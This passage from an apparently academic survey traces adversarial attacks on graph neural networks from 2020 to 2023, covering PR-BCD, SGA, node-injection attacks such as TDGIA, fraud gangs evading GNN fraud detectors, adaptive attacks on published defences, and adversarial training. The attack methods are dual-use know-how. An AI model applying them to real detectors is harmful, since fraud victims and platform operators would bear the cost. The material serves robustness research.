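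A valid certificate must use each class's share of all samples, including discarded ones. In this case A would have only 40%, too little for a certificate. The error matters less when the filter discards few votes, and it does not affect the figures in the table, which come from augmentation alone.

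## 2020–2022: Large graphs and attackers who add nodes

Most early attacks ran out of memory or time at around 20,000 nodes. Two new methods, SGA and PR-BCD, removed this limit. Meanwhile, some researchers argued that real attackers can rarely rewire a graph at will, and began to study attackers who create new nodes instead.

### Why early attacks needed so much memory

Metattack and the projected gradient attack compute a gradient for every pair of nodes, including the vast majority that have no edge. For ogbn-arxiv, the table of gradients has

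$$169{,}343^2 \approx 2.9 \times 10^{10}$$

entries. At four bytes per entry it takes up 115 gigabytes, while the list of existing edges takes up 23 megabytes. Geisler and colleagues calculate that the table would need 24 terabytes for a graph of 2.4 million Amazon products and 49 petabytes for a citation graph of 111 million papers.

An attack also has to hold several tables of this size in memory at once. On Pubmed, one table takes up 1.56 gigabytes and the whole attack uses about 20. At the same ratio, an attack on ogbn-arxiv would need about 1.5 terabytes. Geisler and colleagues ran most of their experiments on a graphics card with 11 gigabytes of memory.

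### PR-BCD: searching a small random block of edges

Geisler and colleagues published PR-BCD (projected randomised block coordinate descent) in 2021. Like the projected gradient attack, it gives each pair of nodes a weight between 0 and 1. The attacker can afford only $\Delta$ flips, so nearly all the weights end up at zero, and there is no need to store them. PR-BCD works on a small block of pairs and keeps replacing the ones that turn out to be useless:

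1. Draw $b$ pairs of nodes at random and give each a weight of zero.
2. Run the model on the graph with these pairs partly flipped, and move each weight along the gradient of the attacker's loss.
3. Project the weights so that each lies between 0 and 1 and they add up to at most $\Delta$.
4. Keep the pairs with positive weights and replace the others with new random pairs. If more than half the weights are positive, also drop the smallest ones until half the block is free.
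5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a set number of rounds, then stop replacing pairs and adjust only the weights.
6. Treat the weights as probabilities, draw several sets of flips within the budget, and return the most damaging set.

*Poisoning × Evasion* (2023), which uses PR-BCD as the basis for its own attacks, compares step 4 to survival of the fittest. The memory PR-BCD needs beyond what the model itself uses grows with the block size $b$ instead of with $n^2$.

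The search covers only a tiny fraction of the possible node pairs in a large graph. On ogbn-arxiv, Mujkanovic and colleagues ran it for 200 rounds with a block of one million pairs, so they examined at most 200 million of the 14 billion possible pairs, or 1.4%. The search can still work if harmful edges are plentiful. A block of that size includes about 12 possible partners for each node, which adds up to as many as 2,400 over 200 rounds. If one node in a thousand would make a very harmful neighbour, the search should find about two for each target.

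On small graphs, PR-BCD did about as well as the attack that stores every pair of nodes, over a wide range of block sizes. On larger graphs, the block size mattered more, though running the attack for more rounds made it stronger. PR-BCD is not guaranteed to find a graph close to the worst one. It also needs a model with usable gradients, while a later attack based on evolutionary search does not. PR-BCD has a single budget for the whole graph, and a 2023 variant called LR-BCD adds a limit for each node.

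### The tanh-margin loss

An attack on a whole graph has to divide its budget among many nodes, and the loss determines how. Cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability, directs some of the budget to nodes that are already misclassified, where it is wasted, as in Metattack. Geisler and colleagues often saw this loss rise during an attack while accuracy stayed the same. The margin loss of Xu and colleagues excludes misclassified nodes, but it gives equal weight to reducing any positive margin, even at nodes classified too confidently to flip.

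Geisler and colleagues replaced both with the tanh-margin loss. For a node with correct class $y$ and scores $z_c$ before the softmax, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} = \tanh\Big(\max_{c \neq y} z_c - z_y\Big)$$

The expression in brackets is the negated margin. The tanh function is steep around zero and nearly flat elsewhere, so the attacker gains most by targeting nodes near the boundary between correct and incorrect classification.

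Suppose there are two classes and the attacker can change one more edge, lowering one node's margin by 0.6. One node is already misclassified, with a margin of −3, and another is barely correct, with a margin of 0.5. Under cross-entropy, the attacker gains 0.58 from the first node and 0.27 from the second, so it targets the node that is already misclassified. Under the tanh-margin loss, the gains are 0.003 and 0.56, so the attacker targets the second node and causes it to be misclassified. The table adds a third node, which is confidently correct.

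| Node | Margin before and after | Gain, cross-entropy | Gain, margin loss | Gain, tanh margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misclassified | −3.0 to −3.6 | 0.58 | 0 | 0.003 |
| Barely correct | 0.5 to −0.1 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Confidently correct | 4.0 to 3.4 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.002 |

A simpler remedy is to leave misclassified nodes out of the cross-entropy. This works for a greedy attack, which never undoes a flip. On Pubmed, it made a GCN's accuracy fall twice as far as ordinary cross-entropy did. In PR-BCD it hardly helps, because the projection in step 3 keeps subtracting the same amount from every weight. Once an edge has made the model misclassify a node, the gradient no longer pushes the edge's weight up, but the subtraction continues until the model classifies the node correctly again, so the node keeps crossing back and forth over the decision boundary. The tanh-margin loss still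 rises a little beyond the boundary, which is enough to keep the node misclassified.

### Results on graphs with millions of nodes

Geisler and colleagues first tested PR-BCD on Cora ML, where the older projected gradient attack also fits into memory. With a budget of 10% of the edges, PR-BCD lowered a GCN's accuracy from 82.7% to 64.5%, and the projected gradient attack lowered it to 66.2%. On ogbn-arxiv, training the model and attacking it together took less than two minutes.

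On the graph of 2.4 million Amazon products, changing about 2% of the edges lowered accuracy to below 60%, roughly the level of a model that ignores the graph. That is about 1.2 million edges, enough to change one link of every product.

An ordinary GCN would not fit into memory for the graph of 111 million papers, so Geisler and colleagues attacked PPRGo's predictions for single nodes. PPRGo is a GNN that replaces repeated averaging over neighbours with one average weighted by PageRank. With a budget of a quarter of the target's links, about 90% of the attacks succeeded, compared with about 30% when PPRGo used the Soft Median in place of that average. Attacks on undefended models needed far fewer changes per link here than on the small graphs. One likely reason is that an attacker who can choose among 111 million papers will find more harmful neighbours.

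### SGA: attacking from a small sub-graph

An attacker who wants to change only one prediction can also save memory by working on just the part of the graph around the target. *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2020) presented SGA, which uses the same kind of linear surrogate as Nettack. With two layers, the surrogate's scores for the target depend only on nodes within two steps, so SGA extracts that neighbourhood and computes gradients there, with exactly the same result as using the surrogate on the whole graph.

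The neighbourhood alone would offer few useful edges to add, so SGA finds the class that the surrogate ranks second for the target and computes the gradients of links to nodes in that class. It adds only the best $\Delta$ of these nodes to the sub-graph as candidates, then flips one edge at a time, recomputing the gradients after each flip. If a new edge brings more nodes within two steps of the target, SGA adds those to the sub-graph too.

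The surrogate is also overconfident. When it gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradients almost vanish and can no longer be used to identify which edges matter. Li and colleagues divide all the scores by 5 before the softmax, which makes the probabilities less extreme and the gradients usable again.

On Pubmed, SGA took an average of 0.02 seconds per target, compared with 40 seconds for Nettack. It also ran on a graph of 232,965 Reddit posts, where Nettack failed. SGA could change as many links as the target had, which was a large budget on Reddit, where the average post has about 100 links. It lowered a GCN's accuracy on 1,000 Reddit targets from 93.6% to 5.4%, but only to 83.6% when it could change just the links of the target's neighbours.

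PR-BCD was stronger than SGA when Geisler and colleagues compared them. On ogbn-arxiv, with a budget of a quarter of the target's links, PR-BCD made a GCN misclassify 92% of the targets, and SGA 58%. Part of the gap arose because PR-BCD had access to the GCN itself, while SGA used its surrogate. Against a model of the same type as SGA's surrogate, the figures were 91% for PR-BCD and 83% for SGA. In Ngo and colleagues' single-edge tests on Cora, where both attacks were planned on surrogates, they were 32% for PR-BCD and 26% for SGA.

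### Attackers who create nodes

PR-BCD can link any two nodes, which few real attackers could do. Zou, Zheng and colleagues (2021) point out in *TDGIA* that the citations in a published paper are hard to change, but an attacker could publish fake papers that cite it. Likewise, a fraudster cannot make two strangers follow each other but can open new accounts.

In a graph injection attack, the attacker leaves the existing graph alone and adds new nodes with features and edges of the attacker's choice:

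$$A' = \begin{pmatrix} A & V \\ V^\top & B \end{pmatrix}, \qquad X' = \begin{pmatrix} X \\ X_{\text{new}} \end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix $V$ contains the links between old and new nodes, and $B$ contains the links among the new ones. The budget limits the number of new nodes, the number of edges per new node and the range of the new nodes' features. Zou and colleagues prove that for any GNN that uses edges at all, there is some graph in which adding nodes changes the prediction for an existing node. SGA cannot produce such an attack, because a new node has no neighbourhood to extract.

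#### The KDD Cup contest and TDGIA

Injection attacks became widely known through the KDD Cup 2020, a data-mining contest with a track for attacking and defending GNNs. The graph had 659,574 papers and 2.9 million links. Attackers tried to lower accuracy on 50,000 test papers by adding up to 500 nodes with at most 100 edges each. They added the nodes after training and had no access to the models. Hundreds of teams submitted attacks and defences.

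The contest attacks did little damage to good defences. Most of the leading attacks could lower a plain GCN's accuracy from 68% to below 35%, but the strongest attack lowered the weighted average accuracy of the 12 best defences only from 68.6% to 64.9%. This average gives more weight to the more robust models.

Zou and colleagues then built TDGIA, which lowered the same average by 8.1 points. It chooses the edges first and the features afterwards. To choose edges, it rates each target $v$ by

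$$\lambda_v = \frac{k_1}{\sqrt{d_v\, d}} + \frac{k_2}{d_v}$$

where $d_v$ is the target's degree, $d$ is the number of edges per new node, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ are constants. The two terms are the weights that a new neighbour would have in a GCN and in a plain average, so the rating is highest for nodes with few links. TDGIA also favours targets that the surrogate still classifies with confidence. Compared with spreading the edges evenly, as most contest teams did, this choice almost doubled the damage.

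TDGIA then optimises the features of the new nodes to minimise the average over all targets of

$$\max(r + \ln p_v,\, 0)^2$$

where $p_v$ is the surrogate's probability for the class it originally predicted and $r$ is a constant. With $r = 2$, a target drops out of the sum once $p_v$ falls below 14%. Like the tanh-margin loss, this stops the attack from spending effort on nodes that are already misclassified.

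The contest defences discarded nodes with close to 100 edges, so Zou and colleagues gave each new node at most 88. The 500 new nodes could therefore have at most 44,000 edges, fewer than one for each test paper.

#### The Graph Robustness Benchmark

The contest favoured defenders because it was transductive, so they could memorise which nodes were genuine and ignore the rest. Zheng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Graph Robustness Benchmark*, corrected this flaw with common rules and public leaderboards. Models train on trusted data and then classify new nodes, attackers act only after training, and neither side knows the other's method. The largest of the benchmark's five graphs is the contest graph. The benchmark covers both injection and edge changes, though Zheng and colleagues consider injection more realistic because changing existing nodes requires authority over them.

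They also divided the test nodes into three groups by degree (number of links), after removing the 5% with the fewest links and the 5% with the most. On the contest graph, they used TDGIA against a graph attention network, a GNN that learns how much weight to give each neighbour. The network's accuracy fell from 59.9% to 42.4% on the group with the fewest links, but only from 75.8% to 75.0% on the group with the most.

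Two general techniques, layer normalisation and adversarial training, did better than the specialised defences of 2019 and 2020. Layer normalisation rescales each node's values inside the network, which limits the effect of extreme features. In adversarial training, the model trains on graphs that already contain an attacker's nodes. With adversarial training, the same attention network lost only 0.2 percentage points over all test nodes under TDGIA. SVD-GCN and GNNGuard could not run on the larger graphs, because the benchmark's versions work on a dense adjacency matrix.

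These scores measure how well defences work against attackers who do not know about them. Zheng and colleagues agree that a defence should not depend on secrecy, but their leaderboard uses attacks designed on a surrogate model. Ngo and colleagues add that the benchmark leaves out poisoning, attacks on single nodes, and comparisons between homophilic and heterophilic graphs.

#### Injected nodes that blend in

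An attacker who can freely set a new node's features tends to choose extreme ones. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability*, found that this damages the graph's homophily, because the new nodes differ sharply from the nodes they are linked to. Similarity-based defences such as GNNGuard can then undo much of the attack.

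Chen and colleagues proposed a stricter standard for an unnoticeable attack, under which the distribution of similarities between nodes and their neighbours may shift only by a set amount. Their remedy for the attacker is to maximise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}} - \lambda\, C(G, G')$$

where $C$ measures the loss of homophily between the original graph $G$ and the altered graph $G'$, and $\lambda$ sets its importance. The penalty has a gradient with respect to the new features, so it fits into existing attacks.

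In the earlier spammer example, one new neighbour with a score of −1.4 was enough to flip the prediction, but a filter might remove such an unusual neighbour. Three new accounts with scores of −0.5 also bring the average down to −0.05. Each is less conspicuous, but the spammer has to create three accounts instead of one.

### Fraud gangs against fraud detectors

Fraud detection is the most natural example for papers on injection to cite, since fraudsters already create fake accounts and often work in groups. In *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks*, Choi, Kim and Whang (2024) simulated such groups on three real datasets: 16,488 news articles, linked if the same users had tweeted them; 45,900 Yelp reviews; and 122,792 claims from an insurance company. They grouped the fraudulent nodes into gangs by metadata or links. Each gang then added new nodes to make the detector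 classify the gang's existing fraudulent nodes as genuine.

Their attack, MonTi, uses a transformer to generate the features and edges of all the new nodes together, and can give some nodes more edges than others. The attacker knows the graph and some of the labels but not the detector, and plans the attack using a GCN as a stand-in for the detector. The targets were three GNNs designed to catch fraudsters who hide among honest users. The table shows the share of the gangs' fraudulent nodes that each detector missed before and after the attack.

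| Dataset | CARE-GNN | PC-GNN | GAGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | 48.0% to 88.4% | 55.6% to 89.4% | 21.7% to 41.3% |
| Yelp reviews | 29.8% to 55.6% | 59.1% to 94.2% | 28.0% to 29.6% |
| Insurance claims | 16.4% to 18.6% | 16.2% to 19.8% | 15.7% to 27.3% |

The damage varied widely. After the attack, PC-GNN missed nearly all the fraudulent reviews, while GAGA was almost unaffected on the same data. In all nine cases, the detector missed more fraud before the attack than the attack caused it to miss afterward.

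A gang may not need an elaborate method. When Choi and colleagues gave the new nodes features copied from random existing nodes, CARE-GNN still missed 78% of the fake news, compared with 89% under the full attack in the same experiment. So about three quarters of the damage did not require specially designed features.

Large gangs evaded detection far better than small ones. Among fake-news gangs with more than 1,000 members and direct neighbours, the share that CARE-GNN missed rose from 55% to 99%. Among those with ten or fewer, it rose from 48% to 59%. However, larger gangs could also add more fake nodes, up to a cap, while the smallest could add only one, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of gang size from the effect of having more fake nodes.

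Choi and colleagues suggest that detectors look for suspicious groups instead of individuals, but they did not test this defence. They also reduced each dataset to a single type of link, although real fraud data often has several.

### How realistic the attackers are

Bahi doubts that real adversaries can rewire arbitrary edges, as most of the attacks up to this point assume. Attacks that add nodes avoid that assumption but keep others. The attackers in the KDD Cup and in the fraud study knew the whole graph, whereas a fraudster on a payment network sees little beyond their own transactions. The attackers in both also chose features directly as lists of numbers, whereas a real spammer has to write a review whose text produces those numbers. Researchers later took up this problem with attacks that inject text. Anyone can cite a paper, but some links, such as friendships on a social network,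 need the other side's consent.

Ma, Ding and Mei (2020) restricted the attacker further in *Towards More Practical Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*. The attacker could access only a few nodes and knew the graph's structure but nothing else about the model. Changing the features of those nodes, without changing their links, could still damage GNNs' performance. This suggests that the threat does not depend entirely on generous assumptions about the attacker, though it is weak evidence of how much harm a restricted attacker could do by changing edges.

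Even so, unrealistic attackers are useful for testing defences, as Geisler and colleagues argue for white-box access. A model that withstands an attacker who can link any two nodes will also withstand one who can make only some of the same changes. But a model may fail against the first attacker and still withstand the second, so the operator of a payment network cannot use a steep fall in accuracy under PR-BCD to predict how much fraud to expect. That depends on what new accounts cost, which links they can form and how soon someone notices them.

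## 2022: Attacks designed for each defence

Researchers who study image classifiers had already learned that a defence can withstand every known attack and still fail against a new one. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting manipulated images. A year later, Anish Athalye and colleagues broke seven of the nine defences they studied. Those seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which means they made the gradient useless to an attacker but did not eliminate the images that could fool the classifier. Adaptive attacks, which are designed for a specific defence, then became the standard test for image defences.

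At the NeurIPS conference in 2022, Mujkanovic and colleagues argued that graph researchers had ignored this lesson. They designed adaptive attacks for seven popular defences and compared the results with those of the usual tests.

### Choosing the defences

They first sorted 49 published defences by whether each one changes the graph, the training procedure or the model's architecture. From each category they picked a defence with public code, usually the most cited. They fixed the list before running any experiments, so they couldn't select defences that had proved easy to break, although the most cited defences are not necessarily the strongest. Ngo and colleagues used the same categories to choose defences for their 2026 benchmark. Both groups left out adversarial training, partly because it needs a clean graph, which a defender doesn't have after a poisoning attack.

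Six of the seven were Jaccard-GCN, SVD-GCN, Pro-GNN, RGCN, GNNGuard and the Soft Median. The seventh, GRAND, changes how the model trains. It blanks out the features of randomly chosen nodes and then averages over neighbourhoods of several sizes:

$$\bar{X} = \frac{1}{K+1} \sum_{k=0}^{K} \hat{A}^k \hat{X}$$

Here $\hat{X}$ is the feature table with some rows set to zero, $\hat{A}$ is the weighted adjacency matrix of a GCN, and $K$ is the largest number of steps. An ordinary neural network then classifies each row of $\bar{X}$. In each training round, GRAND makes several random copies of $\bar{X}$ and penalises the model when its predictions for them disagree. A model trained this way should depend less on any single neighbour.

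The experiments used Cora ML and Citeseer, with five random splits of each graph into 10% training, 10% validation and 80% test nodes. Mujkanovic and colleagues tested every defence against local and global attacks, and against evasion and poisoning, even if its designers had considered only some of these. The budget for global attacks went up to 15% of all edges. For local attacks, they drew 120 target nodes per split, with between 1 and 25 links each, and allowed up to twice as many changes as the target had links.

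Many defences did poorly with their published settings, so Mujkanovic and colleagues retuned most of them to be more robust without losing accuracy on the clean graph. They retuned the undefended GCN in the same way.

### Building an attack for a particular defence

The attacker first works out which changes the defence discards. Jaccard-GCN deletes edges between nodes with too few features in common, so adding such edges wastes the attacker's budget of edge changes. Mujkanovic and colleagues restricted Nettack to edges that pass this filter, and had a first working attack after about half an hour. They also wrote a brute-force local attack, which tries each possible change to a single edge at the target or its neighbours, runs the defended model on each result and keeps the most harmful change. This attack needs no gradients and was often the strongest local attack.

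Gradient-based attacks take more work, because some defences block the gradient. GNNGuard ignores an edge when the similarity of its two ends is below 0.1. Unless the attacker changes this step, the gradient for such an edge is zero, and the attacker can't tell what effect the edge could have. Mujkanovic and colleagues rearranged the calculation so that every edge had a usable gradient. The Soft Median posed a similar problem because it measures distances only between a node and its existing neighbours. During the attack, they measured distances to all other nodes so that missing edges had gradients too.

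In global attacks, they also replaced the attacker's cross-entropy loss with the tanh-margin loss or a close variant. Metattack was weaker when its simulated training used the Adam optimiser than when it used plain gradient descent. With Adam, it did worse than reusing the edges from an evasion attack.

The attack on Pro-GNN needed the most adjustment. The first version worked only if the defender trained with the same random seed as the attacker. Mujkanovic and colleagues solved this by training several copies of the model with different seeds and picking one at random for each step of the attack. They also dropped the nuclear norm from the attacker's copies because it is slow to compute and has no usable gradient.

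After choosing which edges to change, the attacker restores the original defence and measures its accuracy on the altered graph. A poor approximation can therefore weaken the attack, but it can't make the defence look worse than it is.

### How the attack on SVD-GCN works

SVD-GCN replaces the adjacency matrix with a rank-$r$ approximation, which filters out most of the edges Nettack adds. The gradient through this step is also very unstable, and Mujkanovic and colleagues needed about three days to find a way around this instability.

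They split the attacked matrix into the clean matrix $A$ and the attacker's changes $\delta A$, and approximated the truncation as

$$(A + \delta A)_r \approx A_r + \delta A \circ W, \qquad W_{ij} = \frac{P_{ii} + P_{jj}}{2}, \qquad P = \sum_{k=1}^{r} v_k v_k^\top$$

where the $v_k$ are the eigenvectors of the strongest patterns and $\circ$ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. The number $P_{ii}$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well a change to node $i$'s links fits into the patterns that the defence keeps. The weight $W_{ij}$ therefore estimates how much of an edge between $i$ and $j$ survives.

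The values $P_{ii}$ always add up to $r$. With $r = 50$ and the 2,485 nodes of Cora ML, they average 0.02, so an edge between two typical nodes almost disappears. But the strongest patterns are concentrated on a few nodes, most of which have many links. If two of these nodes have values of 0.7 and 0.5, an edge between them keeps a weight of 0.6. The approximation has a stable gradient, and an attacker who follows it finds such edges.

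Changing 2% of the edges, or about 100, reduced SVD-GCN's accuracy on Cora ML to below 24%, far lower than that of an undefended GCN. Most of the harmful changes linked central nodes with many neighbours. LowBlow, the attack that Entezari and colleagues had designed against their own defence, did less damage, even though it could add fractions of edges all over the graph, which the later study did not allow.

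The result also undermines SVD-GCN's assumption that attacks alter the fine detail of the adjacency matrix. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that attacks on SVD-GCN altered the broad patterns more and the fine detail less, and that even attacks on an undefended GCN could succeed by altering the broad patterns.

### Meta-PGD

For poisoning, Mujkanovic and colleagues combined two attacks from 2019. Metattack accounts for training but commits to one flip at a time, while the projected gradient attack (PGD) adjusts all the flips together but, in its basic version, treats the model's weights as fixed. Their new attack, Meta-PGD, gives every pair of nodes a flip weight $s_{ij}$ between 0 and 1 and repeats the step

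$$s \leftarrow \Pi\Big(s + \eta\, \nabla_s\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{attack}}\big(f_{\theta(s)}(A'_s, X),\, y\big)\Big)$$

where $A'_s$ is the partly altered graph and $\theta(s)$ are the weights that the model learns from it. For each step, the attacker simulates the whole training run and follows the gradient back through it. The projection $\Pi$ brings the flips back within the budget. An edge that looked useful early on can lose its weight later, when other changes have made it redundant.

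Like PGD, the attack ends with random sampling, but it samples 100 sets of flips instead of 20. The search can stall if it starts from the clean graph. Against GRAND, it worked well only when it started from edges that Meta-PGD had already found against Pro-GNN. Meta-PGD was slightly more successful than Metattack overall, though not in every case.

### Relative area under the curve

Many papers report accuracy at one or two budgets, and the choice of budget can decide which defence looks best. Mujkanovic and colleagues instead drew a curve of accuracy against budget. For each budget they took the lowest accuracy that any of their attacks achieved, including attacks designed for other defences. They then measured the area between this curve and the accuracy of the graph-blind baseline, $a_{\text{MLP}}$:

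$$\text{RAUC} \;\propto\; \int_0^{b_0} \big(c(b) - a_{\text{MLP}}\big)\, db$$

Here $c(b)$ is the accuracy at budget $b$, and $b_0$ is the budget at which accuracy falls to the baseline. Beyond that point the operator would do better to ignore the graph, so further losses don't count. The relative area under the curve (RAUC) is scaled so that the baseline scores 0% and a model that is always right scores 100%.

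Suppose that the baseline is 60% accurate, that the largest budget is 15% of the edges, and that a defended model has these accuracies:

| Share of edges changed | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack planned on an undefended GCN | 84% | 76% | 69% | 66% |
| Adaptive attack | 84% | 72% | 60% | 50% |

Under the first attack, the model is 24, 16, 9 and 6 points above the baseline. Joining these points with straight lines gives an area of $5 \times (20 + 12.5 + 7.5) = 200$. A perfect model would stay 40 points above the baseline throughout, for an area of $15 \times 40 = 600$, so the RAUC is 33%. Under the adaptive attack, the curve reaches the baseline at a budget of 10%, so the area is $5 \times (18 + 6) = 120$. This gives an RAUC of 20%, which is 40% lower than under the first attack.

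Local attacks made the models misclassify almost every target within the largest budget, so Mujkanovic and colleagues used the whole area under the curve for these attacks, without a baseline.

### What the adaptive attacks revealed

Across the seven defences, adaptive attacks lowered the area by about 40% on average compared with attacks planned on an undefended GCN, as in the invented example. The fall was statistically significant in 85% of cases. For global attacks, this comparison probably understates how much earlier papers overestimated robustness, because Mujkanovic and colleagues ran several attacks on the GCN and transferred the strongest at each budget, which is a harder test than most papers on defences had used.

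Almost half the defences did worse than the undefended GCN, and most of the others were about as robust. GRAND and the Soft Median kept an advantage in some settings, though a smaller one than their designers had reported. GRAND did well on Citeseer but less well on Cora ML. Unlike most other designers, Geisler and colleagues had already tested the Soft Median with gradient attacks on the defended model itself, but it was still less robust to the new attacks than they had estimated.

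These figures are upper bounds on robustness, so a better attack could lower them further. The defences' figures are more likely to fall than the GCN's, because several research groups had developed attacks specifically for GCNs, but few had designed attacks for these defences. The ranking might also change on other kinds of graph, since both test graphs are small citation networks. Mujkanovic and colleagues also ran one test on ogbn-arxiv, using PR-BCD and a version of Jaccard-GCN adapted to the dataset's features. The filter helped somewhat against a transferred attack, but the defended model did slightly worse than a GCN under an adaptive attack.

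The attacks also exploited different weaknesses. Deleting edges was unusually effective against GNNGuard, GRAND and the Soft Median, although most changes were still additions. Attacks on GNNGuard linked nodes with very similar features, which its similarity check lets through. Attacks on Jaccard-GCN joined nodes of different classes as often as attacks on a GCN did, so shared words are a poor sign that two papers belong to the same class.

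Models that were more accurate on the clean graph also tended to have a higher RAUC, whereas researchers in image classification have found that making a model more robust can lower its accuracy. Part of the pattern on graphs follows from the measure, because every curve starts at the model's clean accuracy and a higher start adds area. The pattern is still useful evidence that a graph defence need not sacrifice accuracy, at least for these seven defences. Mujkanovic and colleagues did not rule out that stronger defences might face such a trade-off.

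### A collection of altered graphs as a minimum test

Designing an attack takes time, so Mujkanovic and colleagues published the altered graphs from their experiments. Researchers can test a new defence on each graph, and if its advantage disappears on any of them, the defence is not robust. Attacks designed for one model often work on others, and those designed for Pro-GNN transfer especially well, so the test can quickly expose many weak defences.

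Passing the test proves much less than failing it. When Mujkanovic and colleagues applied every global attack to every model, the attack designed for the model was the strongest in 15 of 16 cases. They also found that if SVD-GCN had been a new defence, and the collection had contained no graphs made to attack it, it would have passed part of the test. Yet SVD-GCN was the weakest of the seven defences when each faced the attack designed for it. They therefore present the collection as a first check, to be followed by an adaptive attack.

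### Attackers who do not know the defence

Few real attackers know a model's parameters, training data and the details of its defence, so Mujkanovic and colleagues accept that transfer attacks are also relevant to security. An operator who keeps a defence secret may get real protection from it. A 40% fall in measured robustness does not mean that attackers will do 40% more damage.

Keeping a defence secret gives more protection when the defence is hard to guess. An attacker who merely suspects that the operator deletes links between dissimilar nodes can get past Jaccard-GCN by linking similar nodes, without knowing any parameters. The attack on Pro-GNN would be much harder to reproduce, because it requires repeatedly training copies of the defended model. A transfer test can't distinguish these cases, because the attacker ignores the defence in both.

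Mujkanovic and colleagues argue that the burden of proof lies with the designers of a defence, who know it best and should make a reasonable effort to break it. They estimate that most of their experiments take a few hours to reproduce, though those on Pro-GNN and GRAND take several days on a graphics card.

### How recent papers tested their defences

Six papers from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the advice has had limited effect. All six propose methods for making GNNs more robust, but only one describes an attack aimed at its own method. The six are not a representative sample.

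The weakest test of robustness changes edges at random, with no attacker choosing them. *AdvSynGNN* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on graphs that a second network had altered, then tested it this way on a protein network. When 5% of the edges were deleted and another 5% added, the model's score fell by 2.1%, compared with 8.0% for a GCN. This is evidence that the model tolerates errors in the data, but little evidence that it resists attacks, because random edges do far less harm than edges an attacker chooses.

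Wang (2025), in *Pruning Graphs by Adversarial Robustness Evaluation to Strengthen GNN Defenses*, removed the 20% of Citeseer's edges that a spectral score marked as fragile. Wang tested this defence with what the paper calls a model-aware attack, which links nodes of different classes that a GCN trained without the defence treats as similar. Wang added the same edges to the original and the pruned graph, so the attack was not adapted to the pruning. The attack was also weak, since adding 678 edges, nearly 15% of the total, lowered the undefended model's accuracy only from 68.4% to 66.2%. The pruned model was 66.2% accurate before the attack and 66.3% after it. Pruning therefore lowered accuracy as much as the attack did, and under attack the pruned model was only 0.1 percentage points more accurate than the undefended one.

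Other papers use stronger attacks but still fix them in advance. *Kernel-Complexity Edge Sanitization for Training-Free Defense against Structural Graph Attacks* (2026) lists Metattack, a min-max attack, DICE, Nettack and random changes as the tests for its edge filter. Cui and colleagues tested GJDNet with a min-max attack, Nettack and random changes. GJDNet ignores a node's neighbours if their similarity to it is far from typical for its neighbourhood. An attacker who knew this could choose new neighbours of typical similarity, as Mujkanovic and colleagues did against simpler filters, but none of the three attacks is designed to evade this rule.

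Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GPromptShield*, report results under "adaptive attacks". They defend graph prompts, which are small learned additions to the input of a GNN whose own weights stay fixed. The attacks are graphs from the 2022 collection, made to defeat SVD-GCN, GRAND, GNNGuard and Jaccard-GCN, so for GPromptShield they are transfer attacks. With five labelled nodes per class, the best version of the method was between 63% and 66% accurate on all eight sets of graphs. This version also learns from labels guessed by a graph-blind model, so some of its stability may come from relying less on the edges. GPromptShield did well on this minimum test, but the paper lacks the stronger test that was supposed to follow, an attack designed for GPromptShield itself.

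The exception is *RGDM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which learns to generate synthetic labelled nodes, with edges, and adds them to the attacked graph before a GNN trains on it. The main experiments use Metattack, Nettack and the projected gradient attack, all computed before the defence is applied. Under the heaviest Metattack on Cora, the synthetic nodes raised the accuracy of a plain GCN by 13.9 percentage points, but that of SG-GSR, a strong existing defence, by only 1.3.

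In an appendix, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such tests may miss an attacker who knows about the defence. They add a test using a version of Metattack designed with full knowledge of the procedure and a budget of 25% of the original edges, and they take the result as support for the modest but consistent gains they report. This attack alters the graph after the synthetic nodes are in place. An attack that altered it earlier, to make the generator produce misleading nodes, would test the new part of the defence.

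## 2023: Adversarial training and the problem of known test nodes

Mujkanovic and colleagues did not study adversarial training, which trains a model on attacked inputs. It is one of the few defences that have remained effective for image classifiers. In 2023, Gosch and colleagues showed that the evidence that it worked on graphs came from a flawed test, which a model could pass perfectly by memorising the graph. They changed the test, the model and the attack, and found that adversarial training could work on graphs.

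### Training against an attacker

Ordinary training looks for weights that give a low loss on the clean graph. Adversarial training looks for weights that give a low loss on the worst graph the attacker can make:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{A' \in \mathcal{B}(A)} \; \sum_{i=1}^{m} \ell\big(f_\theta(A', X)_i,\, y_i\big)$$

The set $\mathcal{B}(A)$ contains every graph within the attacker's budget, and the sum runs over the $m$ labelled nodes. The defender chooses the weights first and the attacker then responds, unlike in a poisoning attack.

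Even the inner problem has too many possible graphs to solve exactly, so researchers alternate between attacking and training. The version that Gosch and colleagues used works as follows:

1. Train the model on the clean graph for ten rounds.
2. Attack the current model, starting from the clean graph and taking 20 gradient steps.
3. Adjust the weights by one step to lower the loss on the attacked graph.
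4. Attack the validation nodes too, and save the weights if the loss on those nodes is the lowest so far.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until 200 rounds pass without improvement, or for at most 3,000 rounds.

The attack in step 2 finds a bad graph but not necessarily the worst one, so the procedure does not guarantee robustness to a stronger attack.

### The early claim

In 2019, Xu and colleagues were the first to train GNNs adversarially with this kind of optimisation, using their projected gradient attack. They trained a GCN against changes to 5% of the edges. Its error rate under attack fell from 28.0% to 22.0% on Cora and from 36.0% to 32.2% on Citeseer, while its error rate on the clean graphs hardly changed. Training took 1,000 rounds instead of the usual 200, and each round included 20 attack steps.

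The protection did not extend far beyond the training budget. When the attack changed 10% of Cora's edges, the model trained at 5% had an error rate of 32.1%, compared with 32.7% for an ordinary GCN. Training at 20% lowered the error rate under a 20% attack from 40.2% to 33.5%, but raised it on the clean graph from 18.1% to 21.3%. Xu and colleagues recommended a training budget of 10% as a compromise.

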